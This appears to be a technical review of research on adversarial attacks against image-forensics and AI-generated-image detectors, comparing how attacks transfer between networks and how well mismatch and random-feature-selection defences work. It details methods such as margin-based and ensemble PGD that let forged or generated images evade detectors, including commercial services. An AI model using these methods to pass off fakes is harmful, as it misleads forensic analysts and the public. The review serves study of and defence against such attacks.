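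In the resizing tests, strong I-FGSM succeeded 69% of the time when the source network was trained on RAISE and the target on VISION, but 0.2% of the time when the datasets were swapped. Barni and colleagues suggest that the training images influence which features a network learns, but they don't explain the asymmetry further. Every resizing detector trained on RAISE resisted every attack. The only one that didn't was trained on VISION, and it was also the least accurate on ordinary images, at 96%. The asymmetry may therefore come from one vulnerable target. If so, a defender can't rely on a mismatch in training data without testing their own detector.

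### How strong the attacks were

Weak I-FGSM changed each pixel by only about a quarter of a grey level on average, and strong I-FGSM by about 2.5. These amounts match a single step at each strength, so the attack usually stopped after its first step. Barni and colleagues treat the strong setting, at a PSNR of 40 dB, as near the limit of acceptable distortion because it left artefacts. However, in *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection* (2024), De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues accept a PSNR of 30 dB as free of visual artefacts.

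The attacks produce fractional pixel values, but ordinary image files store whole numbers, so Barni and colleagues repeated all the tests with rounded pixels. They report, without giving the rates, that rounding had little effect on transfer and mainly weakened the attack on the source network. That fits the size of the changes, since rounding restores a whole-numbered pixel that has moved by a quarter of a grey level. Saving the picture would therefore mostly erase the I-FGSM attack behind the weak results, so its failure to transfer is poor evidence that a mismatch protects against attacks.

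### Changing only the list of classes

Zhao and Stamm (2021), in *The Effect of Class Definitions on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether a small mismatch between the attacker's model and the target is enough to stop an attack. They gave the attacker the target's architecture and training data, and withheld only the list of classes that the target distinguishes.

They took 84,810 photographs from 27 camera models and made altered copies with added noise, blurring or median filtering, each at five settings. They then trained three versions of each of six network architectures. The detector had two classes, unaltered and manipulated. The classifier had four, one for unaltered images and one for each type of manipulation. The parameteriser had sixteen, one for unaltered images and one for each setting of each manipulation. Average accuracy was 99.3% for the detectors,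 98.5% for the classifiers and 77.9% for the parameterisers. The attacker always aimed to have a manipulated image classed as unaltered. All three versions have an "unaltered" class, so one might expect an attack on one version to work on the others.

The I-FGSM attack succeeded on 87% to 98% of images on average, depending on the version, against the network it was built on. Its success rate against the other two versions of the same architecture was zero in all 36 combinations. A second attack used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator to rewrite manipulated images so that they resemble unaltered ones. It succeeded 79% to 93% of the time against the network it was built on. After a change of class list, its average success rate over the six architectures was between 4.5% and 26%, and the highest single result was 53.5%.

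A rate of exactly zero is odd, because even an unattacked network sometimes misclassifies a manipulated image as an original. One possible explanation, which Zhao and Stamm do not discuss, is that I-FGSM adds a faint noise pattern, and added noise is one of the manipulations these networks were trained to detect. The attack would then make every network except its source more likely to classify the image as manipulated. If that is right, the result may not extend to detectors that were not trained to detect added noise.

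The experiment also changed more than the class list, because Zhao and Stamm trained every network from scratch and the versions therefore differ in all their weights. They had no control in which two networks shared a class list but came from separate training runs. Zhao, Chen and Stamm (2021) partly supplied one in a companion paper from the same month, *A Transferable Anti-Forensic Attack on Forensic CNNs Using A Generative Adversarial Network*. They ran the same kind of GAN attack between networks with the same architecture and class list but different training images, and it succeeded 45% of the time. In the first experiment, the success rate averaged about 13% across the 36 combinations with different class lists. The comparison is rough, since the two papers tested different sets of images, but it suggests that changing the class list reduces transfer beyond the effect of retraining.

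### Mismatch as a defence

Barni and colleagues concluded that if attacks rarely transfer, a forensic analyst can make them harder by limiting what the attacker knows, as earlier defences had done for detectors based on standard machine learning. Zhao and Stamm likewise say that changing the class definitions would greatly reduce the impact of attacks. These defences are appealing because the analyst only has to train a network on their own photographs, or with an unusual list of classes, and keep that secret.

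Barni and colleagues had tested only two tasks, and they wanted tests on more tasks and on other kinds of mismatch, such as a difference in training procedure. They could not say why attacks should transfer less often between forensic networks than between other networks, and they expected attack research to examine whether stronger attacks transfer better. *A Survey of Machine Learning Techniques in Adversarial Image Forensics* (2020) overstates their finding. It reports that they "proved" adversarial examples are not transferable against such detectors, which their own 94% result contradicts.

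The bigger problem is that this kind of mismatch relies on keeping the design secret and has no secret key. An attacker has only a modest number of plausible architectures and class lists to consider, and can train a surrogate network for each. Zhao and colleagues did this in the companion paper, using several architectures and all three class lists at once. Their attack succeeded 90% of the time against networks trained on different data, and 76% when the architecture differed as well.

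The experiments by Barni and colleagues and by Zhao and Stamm are also weak evidence that changing only the classifier head would work as a defence, because every target was a separately trained network that differed from the source in all its layers.

### Why forensic networks might differ

Barni, Stamm and Tondi (2018), in *Adversarial multimedia forensics*, point out that forensic analysis usually relies on weak traces. A network that recognises cats can use large, stable shapes, and other networks will use the same ones. Traces such as those left by resizing are faint, so two networks may rely on different sets of them, and an attack that disturbs one set may not disturb the other.

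This could also explain the difference between the two tasks. Barni and colleagues suggest that median filtering with a large window is so easy to detect that the shallow and the deep network learn similar features, which lets the attack transfer.

De Rosa and colleagues found more direct evidence in detectors of AI-generated images. They compared four convolutional detectors with four based on CLIP, a large pre-trained model that processes images with a transformer, which divides the picture into blocks and relates distant blocks to each other. Attacks on the convolutional detectors had most of their energy at medium and high spatial frequencies, meaning fine detail, while attacks on the CLIP detectors had most of theirs at medium and low frequencies. When the team filtered out fine detail, a CLIP detector did best at a cutoff that removed a band the convolutional one largely relied on.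 Attacks transferred poorly between the two families. Within the convolutional family, they transferred easily among three detectors that keep full resolution in their first layer, even though one has a different backbone, but not to the fourth, which shrinks the image immediately. Transfer seems to depend on whether two networks use the same part of the signal, and differing architecture names are a poor guide to that.

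Poor transfer may not be specific to forensics. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, trained networks to tell bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women, using pictures from two search engines. Most attacks did badly when the source and target had different architectures, even though the team allowed heavy distortion. Transfer was worst for bikes and motorbikes, which the networks separated almost perfectly, and best for men and women, where they made the most mistakes. Forensic detectors are also mostly two-class networks with very high accuracy, which may be why they resist transferred attacks. The median-filter results do not fit this explanation, because those detectors were the most accurate in the study by Barni and colleagues but also the easiest to fool.

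The remaining explanation is the choice of attack. Li, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics*, note that popular attack software looks for the smallest change that works, so its attacks only just succeed on the source network.

Attack strength does not fully explain which attacks transfer, however. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) allowed changes of up to 16 grey levels, about six times the strong setting of 2018, yet the transfer of attacks built on a single detector still depended on the detectors' families. They measured damage by the drop in AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen fake above a randomly chosen real image. Attacks on CLIP detectors lowered the AUROC of two convolutional detectors by less than 6%.

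Uneven transfer between detectors also reappeared in later work. In Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024), *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, an attack built on one convolutional detector cut another's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.01, while the reverse attack lowered the first's only from 0.85 to 0.76. Eddoubi and colleagues found the same imbalance between the same two designs.

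The most worrying of these results for a defender who plans to change only the head concern detectors that share a feature extractor. One detector tested by Eddoubi and colleagues puts a linear classifier on CLIP's final features. Another adds features from CLIP's intermediate layers and has its own learned projection and classification head. An attack built on the first detector lowered the second's AUROC by 92%, and an attack built on the second lowered the first's by 78%.

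## 2019: random selection from a network's hidden layer, with a retrained or SVM head

In *Effectiveness of Random Deep Feature Selection for Securing Image Manipulation Detectors* (2019), Barni, Nowroozi and colleagues tested a source network and a target classifier that share every convolutional layer and differ only in the head. Chen and colleagues had left open how to apply random feature selection to convolutional networks, which learn their own features. Barni and colleagues randomly selected features from the flatten layer. They also trained heads on all of that layer's features. These heads are the most useful part of the study because they show how many attacks fail against any new head, even without a secret key.

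The team notes that most other randomised defences for deep networks changed the input at random each time the network ran. Here the defender selects features at random once, before training, and keeps the same selection.

### Building the detector

The defender starts from a trained network h(φ(x)) and leaves the feature extractor φ untouched. For each training image they read off the n features at the flatten layer. A secret key determines which k of the n to keep, and the defender trains a new head h′ on those k numbers alone. If S is the matrix that picks them out, the finished detector computes

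$$h'\big(S\,\varphi(x)\big).$$

At test time, the same key selects the same k features. Changing the key requires training a new head, because the old one was trained with a particular feature at each of its inputs.

Both detectors use the same feature map φ, so an attack that fools the old head shifts the k features used by the new head exactly as it shifts them for the old one.

Barni and colleagues tried two kinds of head. One has the same structure as the original fully connected layers but takes k inputs instead of n, and the other is an SVM. They call the SVM linear in the abstract and much of the text, but their description of the experiments specifies a Gaussian kernel, so the results are for a nonlinear SVM. They may have used a kernel because Chen and colleagues had found that linear SVMs separate the classes poorly when k is small.

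The two networks came from the 2018 transfer study. The shallow one, here called BayarNet2016, has a head with two layers of 4,096 units. The deep one is BarniNet2018, and its head has a single layer of 250. Each network had to detect resizing and median filtering, as in that study, and also contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation (CL-AHE), which caps the change in contrast. The images were greyscale patches of 64 by 64 pixels, cut from 8,156 uncompressed RAISE photographs.

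That patch size gives n = 1,728 features for BayarNet2016 and n = 3,200 for BarniNet2018. Nowroozi (2020) explains the choice in *Machine Learning Techniques for Image Forensics in Adversarial Setting*, a PhD thesis that repeats the experiments' four tables. Far fewer features would leave too little to randomise, and far more would require too much training.

The team trained heads on k = 5, 10, 30, 50, 200, 400 and 600 randomly selected features, and on all n features. They made 50 random draws for each reduced size, but skipped k = 600 for BarniNet2018 to save time, giving about 3,900 heads in total. They trained each head on 20,000 patches per class, compared with 100,000 for the original BayarNet2016 and 500,000 for the original BarniNet2018.

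### The attacker and the three attacks

The attacker has the original network, including its weights, and changes the pixels of a manipulated patch until that network classifies it as unmanipulated. The attacker doesn't know that the defender uses a different head. Barni and colleagues call this setting "semi white-box" and point out that even an attacker who knew about the defence would not know which features were selected or how many. But no attacker in the experiments knows about the defence, so the results don't show how well it works when only the selection is secret.

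The attacks were L-BFGS, I-FGSM and PGD, all from the software package Foolbox. Each test used 500 attacked patches, and 98% to 100% of the attacks fooled the original network. The average PSNR was between 40 and 70 dB, often above 60, so most of the attacks barely changed the image.

The 2019 I-FGSM attacks used the weak setting from the 2018 transfer study. Nowroozi's thesis reports that rounding the pixels weakens this attack. On median filtering, its transfer rate from the shallow network to the deep one fell from 18.1% to 0.4%. L-BFGS attacks, which change some pixels by larger amounts, transferred 27.2% of the time with or without rounding. Barni and colleagues don't report rounding their 2019 attacks, so the I-FGSM attacks they measured might not work once the image is saved with rounded pixels.

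PGD takes almost the same steps as I-FGSM, but on resizing and median filtering it transferred least of the three attacks to every head that used all the features. This is probably because Foolbox automatically searched over PGD's step size and permitted change, which reduces the perturbation until the attack barely succeeds. In similar tests, Li and colleagues measured a PSNR of 67 to 75 dB for basic PGD, against 58 to 60 dB for I-FGSM. On CL-AHE, PGD with these settings usually failed to find an adversarial patch, so the team switched the search off and let every pixel change by up to 1% of the full range. The PGD results for CL-AHE therefore come from a cruder attack with more distortion.

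### How much retraining does by itself

The table shows two of the tests on BayarNet2016. All figures are percentages of correct decisions.

| Head | Features used | Resizing, no attack | Resizing, I-FGSM | Median filter, no attack | Median filter, L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,728 | 91.3 | at most 2 | 98.8 | at most 2 |
| Retrained | 1,728 | 98.0 | 0.6 | 99.0 | 39.7 |
| SVM | 1,728 | 95.1 | 31.0 | 98.0 | 5.0 |
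| Retrained | 30 | 97.0 | 43.4 | 96.8 | 56.1 |
| SVM | 30 | 92.8 | 70.1 | 94.5 | 50.7 |

The retrained head with all 1,728 features has the same structure as the original and involves no random selection. On the resizing task, I-FGSM attacks still fooled it almost every time. On the median filtering task, it withstood 39.7% of the L-BFGS attacks, even though the defender had only retrained the same layers on part of the same data.

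There were 18 such tests, covering two networks, three tasks and three attacks. Accuracy under attack ranged from 0.6% to 93.9%, and was above 70% in eight of the tests. BarniNet2018 was especially hard to attack on resizing, where its retrained head correctly classified 75.2% of the I-FGSM patches, 81.2% of the L-BFGS patches and 89.8% of the PGD patches. This robustness does not come from a secret key, and an attacker who guessed that the head was new could train one too.

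The most likely cause is that these attacks only just succeed, so many fail when a second training run shifts the decision boundary slightly. Barni and colleagues instead read the result as further evidence that attacks on forensic networks generally don't transfer. Testing a stronger attack would help distinguish the two explanations, because it should get past a retrained head if the first is right.

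The retrained heads also differ from the originals on ordinary patches, in ways the paper doesn't discuss. With all features, retraining raised BarniNet2018's accuracy on resizing from 95.1% to 100% and lowered BayarNet2016's accuracy on CL-AHE from 90.5% to 80.5%. Retraining the same layers on less data should not change accuracy this much, so the two training procedures must differ in some other way, perhaps in the learning rate, which was ten times lower for the new heads, or in the stopping rule. The comparison between original and retrained heads is therefore less controlled than it appears.

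### The SVM helps about as often as it hurts

An SVM changes the classifier's architecture as well as its weights, and Barni and colleagues expected it to stop more attacks than a retrained head. They write that it did, but their tables support this only for some detectors. With all features, the SVM raised BayarNet2016's accuracy under I-FGSM on resizing from 0.6% to 31.0%. On median filtering, it lowered accuracy from 39.7% to 5.0% under L-BFGS and from 81.9% to 29.6% under PGD. Over the 18 tests, the SVM did better than the retrained head in nine, worse in eight and the same in one.

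The Gaussian kernel may partly explain this. The SVM's score approaches the constant b as the features move away from all training examples. If an attack moves the features that far, the sign of b determines the answer for all such patches, and it could favour "manipulated" in one detector and "original" in another. Nobody has checked whether the attacked features lie that far out. Still, a defender could not have predicted from the type of classifier alone which tasks the SVM would protect.

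### What the random draw adds

The next table gives averages calculated from the published results. The middle column averages all 18 tests. The last column averages six results, one for the most damaging attack on each combination of network and task.

| Head | k | No attack | All attacks | Most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | n | 95.9% | 50.5% | 25.9% |
| SVM | n | 94.9% | 51.5% | 26.6% |
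| Retrained | 30 | 93.4% | 64.0% | 45.7% |
| SVM | 30 | 92.6% | 68.0% | 52.1% |
| Retrained | 10 | 89.1% | 67.3% | 55.2% |
| SVM | 10 | 87.9% | 68.5% | 57.0% |

The original network classified at most 2% of the attacked patches correctly. Across all attacks together, at least three quarters of the protection at k = 30 comes from having a new head, and random selection adds 13 to 17 percentage points. Against the most damaging attack, random selection adds 20 to 25 points, nearly as much as the new head. The second comparison matters more for security, although an attacker who can't see the target would have to guess which attack to use. I-FGSM would usually have been a good guess, because with all features in use it did the most damage on resizing and median filtering for both networks and both heads. L-BFGS did the most damage on CL-AHE.

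The effect of cutting k to 30 varied with how well the attack had transferred. In the ten tests where the retrained head with all features got fewer than 40% of the attacked patches right, the cut raised accuracy every time, by 14 to 43 points. In the eight tests where retraining alone had kept accuracy above 70%, it lowered accuracy six times. The SVM heads showed the same pattern, with accuracy rising in the ten tests where the attack had transferred well and falling in six of the eight where it had not.

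Any change that makes a detector worse could produce some of this improvement, because a poor detector's accuracy moves towards 50%. Random guesses would classify half the attacked patches correctly, so substituting them for BayarNet2016's retrained resizing detector would raise accuracy under I-FGSM from 0.6% to 50%. The gains at k = 30 mostly have a different cause. Retrained BayarNet2016 heads with 30 features still classified 97.0% of ordinary patches correctly in the resizing test, while their accuracy under I-FGSM rose to 43.4%. The defence needs heads like these, which classify ordinary patches as the original does but classify many attacked ones differently.

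The large gains came only when k was 50 or less, under 3% of BayarNet2016's 1,728 features. Reducing the features to 600 raised the retrained heads' accuracy under I-FGSM only from 0.6% to 5.4% on resizing and from 4.3% to 6.0% on median filtering. Like the SPAM features, the learned ones evidently overlap so much that a third of them behave nearly like the whole set.

Reducing k did not always improve accuracy under attack, however. With an SVM on BayarNet2016's features, accuracy on attacked resized patches was highest at k = 50, at about 75% for all three attacks. At k = 10 it was about 60%, and accuracy without an attack had dropped from 94.3% to 87.0%, so 50 is the better choice for that detector. For median filtering on the same network, accuracy under I-FGSM kept rising as k fell, but it reached only 47.5% at k = 5, where the SVM misclassified nearly a fifth of unattacked patches.

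The rows for all n features need some caution, because every comparison depends on them. There is only one way to draw all the features, and the paper doesn't say how many heads the team trained for those rows. If it was one per detector, a single unusual training run could distort the baseline. Some of the figures jump oddly. On CL-AHE, BarniNet2018's retrained heads classified 83.6% of the I-FGSM patches correctly with 400 features, but 34.0% with all 3,200. A misprint could also explain this. Accuracy with k = 30 in this test is 42 points higher than with the full set, but 7 points lower than with k = 400. The gains for BayarNet2016 on resizing are more reliable, because they are just as large when compared with k = 600, where the figures average 50 draws.

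As in the 2018 experiments, however, the paper gives no spread across draws, so the risk of an unlucky key remains unknown.

### When the draw makes a detector worse

BarniNet2018's resizing detector lost the most accuracy. It classified 89.8% of the PGD patches correctly with all features and a retrained head, 81.8% with 30 features, and 71.9% with 10.

Most of this error occurs even without an attack, where accuracy fell from 100% to 92.7% and then to 78.6% over the same range of k. PGD was already failing against the retrained head, so random selection could add little protection, and it removed features the detector needed. BarniNet2018 seems to spread its information about resizing over many features, since five random features gave 97.2% accuracy on median filtering but only 74.4% on resizing. A sensible k therefore depends on the task and the network, and using one value for every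 detector will reduce the accuracy of some.

### Accuracy under attack counts only manipulated patches

BayarNet2016 appears to work better under attack on CL-AHE. The retrained head with all features correctly classified 80.5% of ordinary patches, compared with 91.8% of patches attacked with PGD and 93.9% of those attacked with I-FGSM.

Accuracy without an attack is measured on equal numbers of original and manipulated patches, but accuracy under attack is measured only on manipulated ones, because the team attacked only that class. Nowroozi reasonably argues that a forger wants to pass a manipulated image off as an original and has no use for the opposite error. But this choice favours a head biased towards the label "manipulated". A head that labelled every patch this way would have 50% accuracy without an attack and 100% under attack.

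The size of the possible bias follows from the published figures. Let T be the share of manipulated patches that a head detects without an attack, and O the share of originals that it passes. Accuracy without an attack is then

$$A = \frac{T + O}{2}.$$

Suppose the attack never makes a manipulated patch easier to detect, and the 500 attacked patches are typical of their class. For the retrained head with all features, T must be at least 93.9%. Since A is 80.5%, O can be at most 67.1%, so this detector would wrongly flag at least about a third of genuine images as manipulated.

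Another possible explanation is that the perturbation resembles the effect of CL-AHE, which also strengthens fine detail. The 500 patches might also have been easier to classify than average, because Nowroozi may have attacked only patches that the source network had classified correctly, as in the transfer experiments.

The results for k = 5 suggest that at least the smallest heads are biased towards labelling patches as manipulated. The three attacks differ a lot in how well they work against the larger CL-AHE heads, but with five features the retrained heads classified 87.4%, 89.2% and 88.0% of the attacked patches correctly. Such similar results would be expected if the attacks no longer had any effect and the heads labelled about 88% of manipulated patches correctly, attacked or not. Accuracy without an attack was 73.0%, so the heads would then have classified only about 58% of originals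 correctly. A detector that wrongly flags two originals in five would be of little use to a forensic analyst, even though the rise against L-BFGS from 35.1% with all features to 88.0% with five looks like the defence's greatest success on this task.

To settle the matter, one could simply measure the share of the same 500 patches that each head detects before the attack. Nowroozi's thesis reports detection rates for manipulated images in the transfer experiments but not for these heads. The objection applies much less to the median-filter results, because those detectors were over 94% accurate at k = 30, which leaves little room for bias.

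### The mixed conclusion and the 2024 chapter

Barni and colleagues conclude that their randomisation defence "somewhat helps" to reduce transfer, and that in some cases a new architecture, or just a retrained head, is enough without it. Their tables support both conclusions, though switching to the SVM is sufficient in fewer cases than they suggest.

*Random Deep Feature Selection's Efficiency in Securing Image Manipulation Detectors*, a 2024 book chapter, summarises the method more favourably. Its abstract describes three tasks, two networks and three classes of attack, as in 2019, and mentions no new experiment. It lists average filtering where the earlier paper had median filtering, which may only be a rewording. The 2019 abstract says that randomisation helps, even if retraining or a new architecture is sometimes enough. The 2024 abstract makes a different claim, that randomisation helps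 even in cases where retraining or a new architecture could prevent transfer. The 2019 tables mostly contradict this, because random selection usually lowered accuracy in those cases. The chapter's abstract gives no reason to raise the 2019 estimate of how much random selection helps.

Barni and colleagues left testing the key itself to later work. They suggest an adaptive attack on an "expected" version of the classifier, averaged over many possible draws. A year later, *A Survey of Machine Learning Techniques in Adversarial Image Forensics* listed the same experiment as future research. Nowroozi also asks how much an attacker could learn about the key by querying a detector.

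The paper suggests that defenders regularise the features while training the original network, to bring them closer to the conditions of the 2018 theory. It gives no details, but the theory predicted the best protection for correlated features of similar variance, and ordinary training does not ensure that a network's features have similar variance.

Barni and colleagues' first priority was to build stronger attacks, which they expected to be difficult. An attack could run until the PSNR reaches a set limit, or until the source network's score passes the decision boundary by a safe margin. They warned that neither approach necessarily makes the attack transfer better, because a convolutional network's decision boundary is so complicated that distortion and score are both poor measures of how far past it an image is.

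## 2020 onwards: attacks built to transfer

In 2019, Barni and colleagues warned about stronger attacks and mentioned two methods for producing them. Two of those researchers, Tondi and Barni, worked on both methods with Li and Ni in May 2020. One method, running an attack until the PSNR reached a set limit, was hard to control because more distortion did not reliably make the attack stronger. The other, running it until the source network was wrong by a safe margin, worked in most cases.

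### Why minimal attacks transfer badly

A minimal attack, the kind that standard toolboxes produce, moves the image just across the source network's decision boundary, so a small shift in that boundary can undo it. If the target's boundary were equally likely to be closer to the original image or farther from it, such attacks would succeed about half the time. But in tests by Li and colleagues, minimal Carlini-Wagner and PGD attacks fooled the target less than 10% of the time, so the target's boundary must usually lie farther along the attack's path than the source's. A likely reason is that the attack follows a direction in which the source's boundary is unusually close, and that closeness is partly an accident of how the source network was trained.

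Li and colleagues changed the stopping rule. Just before its final step, a network has one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Their attack stops only when

$$z_{\text{wrong}} - z_{\text{true}} > c,$$

where the z's are the logits of the two classes and c is the chosen margin. If the attack can't reach the margin, it counts as a failure.

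With two classes, the wrong class has probability 1/(1 + e^(−c)) at margin c. That is 50% at c = 0 and 99.9994% at c = 12, so raising the margin from 12 to 13 barely changes the probability, although the gap between the logits grows by 1. The Carlini-Wagner attack already had a confidence setting of this kind, but the standard software doesn't always reach the requested value, so Li and colleagues enforced the margin in that attack too.

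The experiments used the shallow and deep forensic networks from the earlier studies and added VGG-16, a general image-recognition network with 13 convolutional layers. The tasks were detecting median filtering, resizing, and faint random noise. Each test used 500 manipulated patches. The table shows the results for median filtering, with VGG-16 as the source and the shallow network as the target, both trained on RAISE.

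| Margin c | Carlini-Wagner success | PSNR | PGD success | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4% | 69.1 dB | 5.4% | 67.5 dB |
| 12 | 50.6% | 54.6 dB | 55.0% | 52.0 dB |
| 12.5 | 70.1% | 51.5 dB | 79.0% | 48.9 dB |
| 13 | 91.2% | 48.1 dB | 94.6% | 45.4 dB |

Raising the root-mean-square change per pixel from about 0.09 to about 1 grey level, which is still small, made the Carlini-Wagner attack work nearly always, when before it had nearly always failed.

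### Other mismatches, and the cost in resizing

Li and colleagues also tried networks trained on different photographs, and pairs that differed in both architecture and training data. The next table gives the PGD results for the other pairs they report, at c = 0 and at the largest margin tested. That margin varies between pairs because each network's logits have a different scale.

| Task | Source → target | Success, c = 0 | Success, largest c | PSNR, largest c |
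|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median filter | Shallow, RAISE → deep, RAISE | 0.2% | 83.6% | 43.5 dB |
| Median filter | Shallow, RAISE → shallow, VISION | 0.2% | 96.6% | 43.5 dB |
| Median filter | VGG, RAISE → VGG, VISION | 0.4% | 93.0% | 52.0 dB |
| Median filter | Shallow, VISION → deep, RAISE | 0.0% | 83.0% | 43.1 dB |
| Resizing | VGG, RAISE → shallow, RAISE | 1.8% | 52.0% | 28.9 dB |
| Resizing | Shallow, RAISE → deep, RAISE | 0.4% | 82.8% | 31.6 dB |
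| Resizing | Shallow, RAISE → shallow, VISION | 9.8% | 59.8% | 42.3 dB |
| Resizing | VGG, RAISE → VGG, VISION | 5.8% | 66.8% | 42.0 dB |
| Resizing | Shallow, VISION → deep, RAISE | 0.8% | 40.0% | 31.2 dB |
| Noise | VGG, RAISE → shallow, RAISE | 5.8% | 82.8% | 46.8 dB |
| Noise | Shallow, RAISE → shallow, VISION | 0.2% | 94.0% | 43.0 dB |

PGD ended above 80% in every median-filter and noise test, but in only one of the five resizing tests.

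The extra distortion does not fully explain the gain. In 2018, when Barni and colleagues attacked a resizing detector with strong I-FGSM, 0.2% of the attacks transferred from the shallow to the deep network at a PSNR of about 40 dB. Li and colleagues used the same two architectures, photo collection and type of attack with a margin of 50, and 66.2% transferred with slightly less distortion, at 41.9 dB. The comparison isn't exact because they trained new networks, but that is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. The 2018 attack usually stopped after one large step, whereas the later one kept correcting its direction until the source network misclassified the image with high confidence.

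This removes most of the support for using mismatch alone as a defence. Training on private photographs or picking an unusual architecture protects a forensic analyst mainly against people who run attack software on its default settings.

Some protection remains for resizing. With VGG-16 as the source and the shallow network as the target, the attacks reached success rates of 52% to 64%, depending on the method, at about 29 to 32 dB. At 30 dB the root-mean-square change is about 8 grey levels. Li and colleagues regard image quality above 30 dB as good, but Barni and colleagues had seen artefacts at 40 dB, so a viewer may well notice the changes. When the deep network was the source and the shallow one the target, a larger margin raised success only to about 20%. Li and colleagues attribute this to gradients too close to zero to guide the attack.

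However, the distortion needed for an attack to transfer depends more on the pair of networks than on the task. On the resizing task, the Carlini-Wagner attack transferred from the shallow to the deep network 82.4% of the time at 45.9 dB, which is a small change by these standards. An attacker who can't see the target doesn't know how much distortion is needed, and choosing the largest possible margin isn't always safest. When the margin c rose from 80 to 100 for this pair, success fell from 85.2% to 80.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that some images had crossed the target's decision boundary twice and ended up back on the correct side.

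### Varying the input during the attack

Another way to improve transfer is to stop the attack from depending on exact details of the source network. The diverse-inputs version of I-FGSM does this by altering the image at random before computing a gradient. At each step in these tests, with probability one half, it shrank the 128-pixel patch to a random size of at least 100 pixels and padded it back to full size. A perturbation that still works after these changes should be more likely to work on another network.

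The diverse-inputs attack did improve transfer, but it usually needed more distortion than the margin to do so. On median filtering from VGG-16 to the shallow network, one step of the attack succeeded 51.8% of the time at 48.3 dB, while I-FGSM with a margin of 12 reached 71.0% at nearly the same PSNR. Diverse inputs did better on resizing between shallow networks trained on different photographs, with 80.0% success at 41.2 dB against 67.2% at 41.7 dB for the margin. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker could combine the two methods. Adding momentum, which carries over part of the direction from earlier steps, made little difference to either.

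The diverse-inputs attack did worst on noise detection. Between shallow networks trained on different photographs, its transfer rate was only 21.4%, at 37.4 dB, while I-FGSM with a margin reached 88.2% at 41.0 dB. The second result suggests that attacks can get past detectors trained on noise, at least when they aim for a margin. This weakens one possible explanation for the zero transfer rates that Zhao and Stamm measured, which is that the attack's own noise reveals it to such detectors.

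The noise results need a caveat because most of the successful attacks changed the image more than removing the noise entirely would have. The manipulation was noise with a standard deviation of one grey level, which corresponds to a PSNR of about 48 dB.

### Detectors of AI-generated images

An attacker who wants to pass off an AI-generated picture as a photograph usually can't inspect the detector, so transfer is important. In the RAID benchmark (2025), attacks built on a single detector worked mainly against detectors of the same family. Eddoubi and colleagues then attacked six detectors together and tested the resulting images on a seventh, leaving out each of the seven in turn. Each attack took ten PGD steps to increase the average loss of the six detectors and changed no pixel by more than 16 grey levels.

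They measured success as the relative fall in AUROC, not the share of images fooled, so their figures can't be compared directly with those of Li and colleagues. AUROC fell by 54.7% to 97.6%, depending on the detector left out. Two convolutional detectors, which attacks on CLIP models had barely affected, fell from an AUROC of 0.99 to 0.13 and 0.26. Random noise within the same limits, added as a control, lowered AUROC by only 10% to 16% on average.

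These targets still resembled detectors in the attacked group, though. When one of the three CLIP detectors was left out, the group still included the other two, and when one of the two convolutional detectors was left out, it still included the other. A single similar detector could even be a better surrogate than the group. An attack on one of the convolutional detectors alone cut the other's AUROC by 99.3%, compared with 73.5% for the attack on six. The advantage of attacking a group is that the attacker does not have to guess the target's family.

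Eddoubi and colleagues also attacked all seven and tried the images on nine further detectors. AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.15 on one of these and from 0.93 to 0.34 on another. Three other recent detectors lost 20% to 25%. The remaining four were simple linear classifiers on pre-trained feature extractors, and three of those lost only 13% to 15%, about as much as the original seven had lost with random noise.

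That last result is relevant to defences that change the head. One of the original seven detectors is also just a linear classifier on a pre-trained extractor, CLIP. It lost 86.5% when it was left out of the attack, while linear classifiers on two versions of DINOv2, an extractor that learned from images without labels, lost 14.7% and 12.6% under the attack on all seven. The heads are all linear, and the important difference is that the attacked group contained other CLIP detectors but none built on DINOv2. A defender who keeps the extractor and replaces the head is in the same position as the CLIP detector.

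The perturbations in RAID are much larger than those in the forensic studies. If every pixel moved by the full 16 grey levels, the PSNR would be 24 dB, and Eddoubi and colleagues decline to call the changes imperceptible. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers when saving the images made almost no difference. JPEG compression at quality 75 weakened the attacks on the CLIP detectors, to between 45% and 67%, but weakened those on the convolutional detectors much less. With the limit halved to 8 grey levels and no compression, the attacks still caused falls of 48% to 94%.

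In a small test of two commercial services on 50 generated images, the attack reduced Sightengine's recognition rate from 66% to 0% and HIVE's from 60% to 44%.

Papers from 2026 report similar weaknesses in reconstruction-based detectors, which pass an image through a generative model and judge it by how closely the output matches the original. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026), the attacker knows the method but not which of three autoencoders the detector uses to compress and rebuild the image. Attacks built on any one autoencoder remained effective against all three. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) tests mismatches in training data and in detection method separately, and finds detectors highly vulnerable under both. Keeping such a choice secret seems to give little protection when all the options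 rely on the same evidence.

### More surrogates, and less similar ones

In general image recognition, attacks usually transfer better when they are built on more surrogates. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, found that transfer improved steadily as they added surrogates, and reached success rates above 90% even on proprietary models such as GPT-4o.

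A year later, Brau, Pintor and colleagues found in *TransferBench* that success depended mostly on which surrogates an attacker used. Attacks transferred well from surrogates in the target's own family, but much less from groups drawn from other families. Earlier evaluations had mostly used surrogates from the target's own family. Elaborate ways of combining surrogates did no better than averaging their losses, although Eddoubi and colleagues found an exception on their detectors, where a method targeting weaknesses common to all the surrogates raised the mean fall in AUROC from 81.7% to 89.6%.

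Using several surrogates need not take much computation. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), attacking only two of four surrogates at each step cut the running time from 5.4 to 3.1 minutes and lowered average success by less than one percentage point. An attacker may not have to train several networks either. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Models Training* (2025) uses snapshots saved during one training run as the surrogates. With only 5,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, the attacks succeeded 98.4% of the time on average. Keeping training data private gives little protection if an attacker can do this well with so few images, though CIFAR-10 is an easy test.

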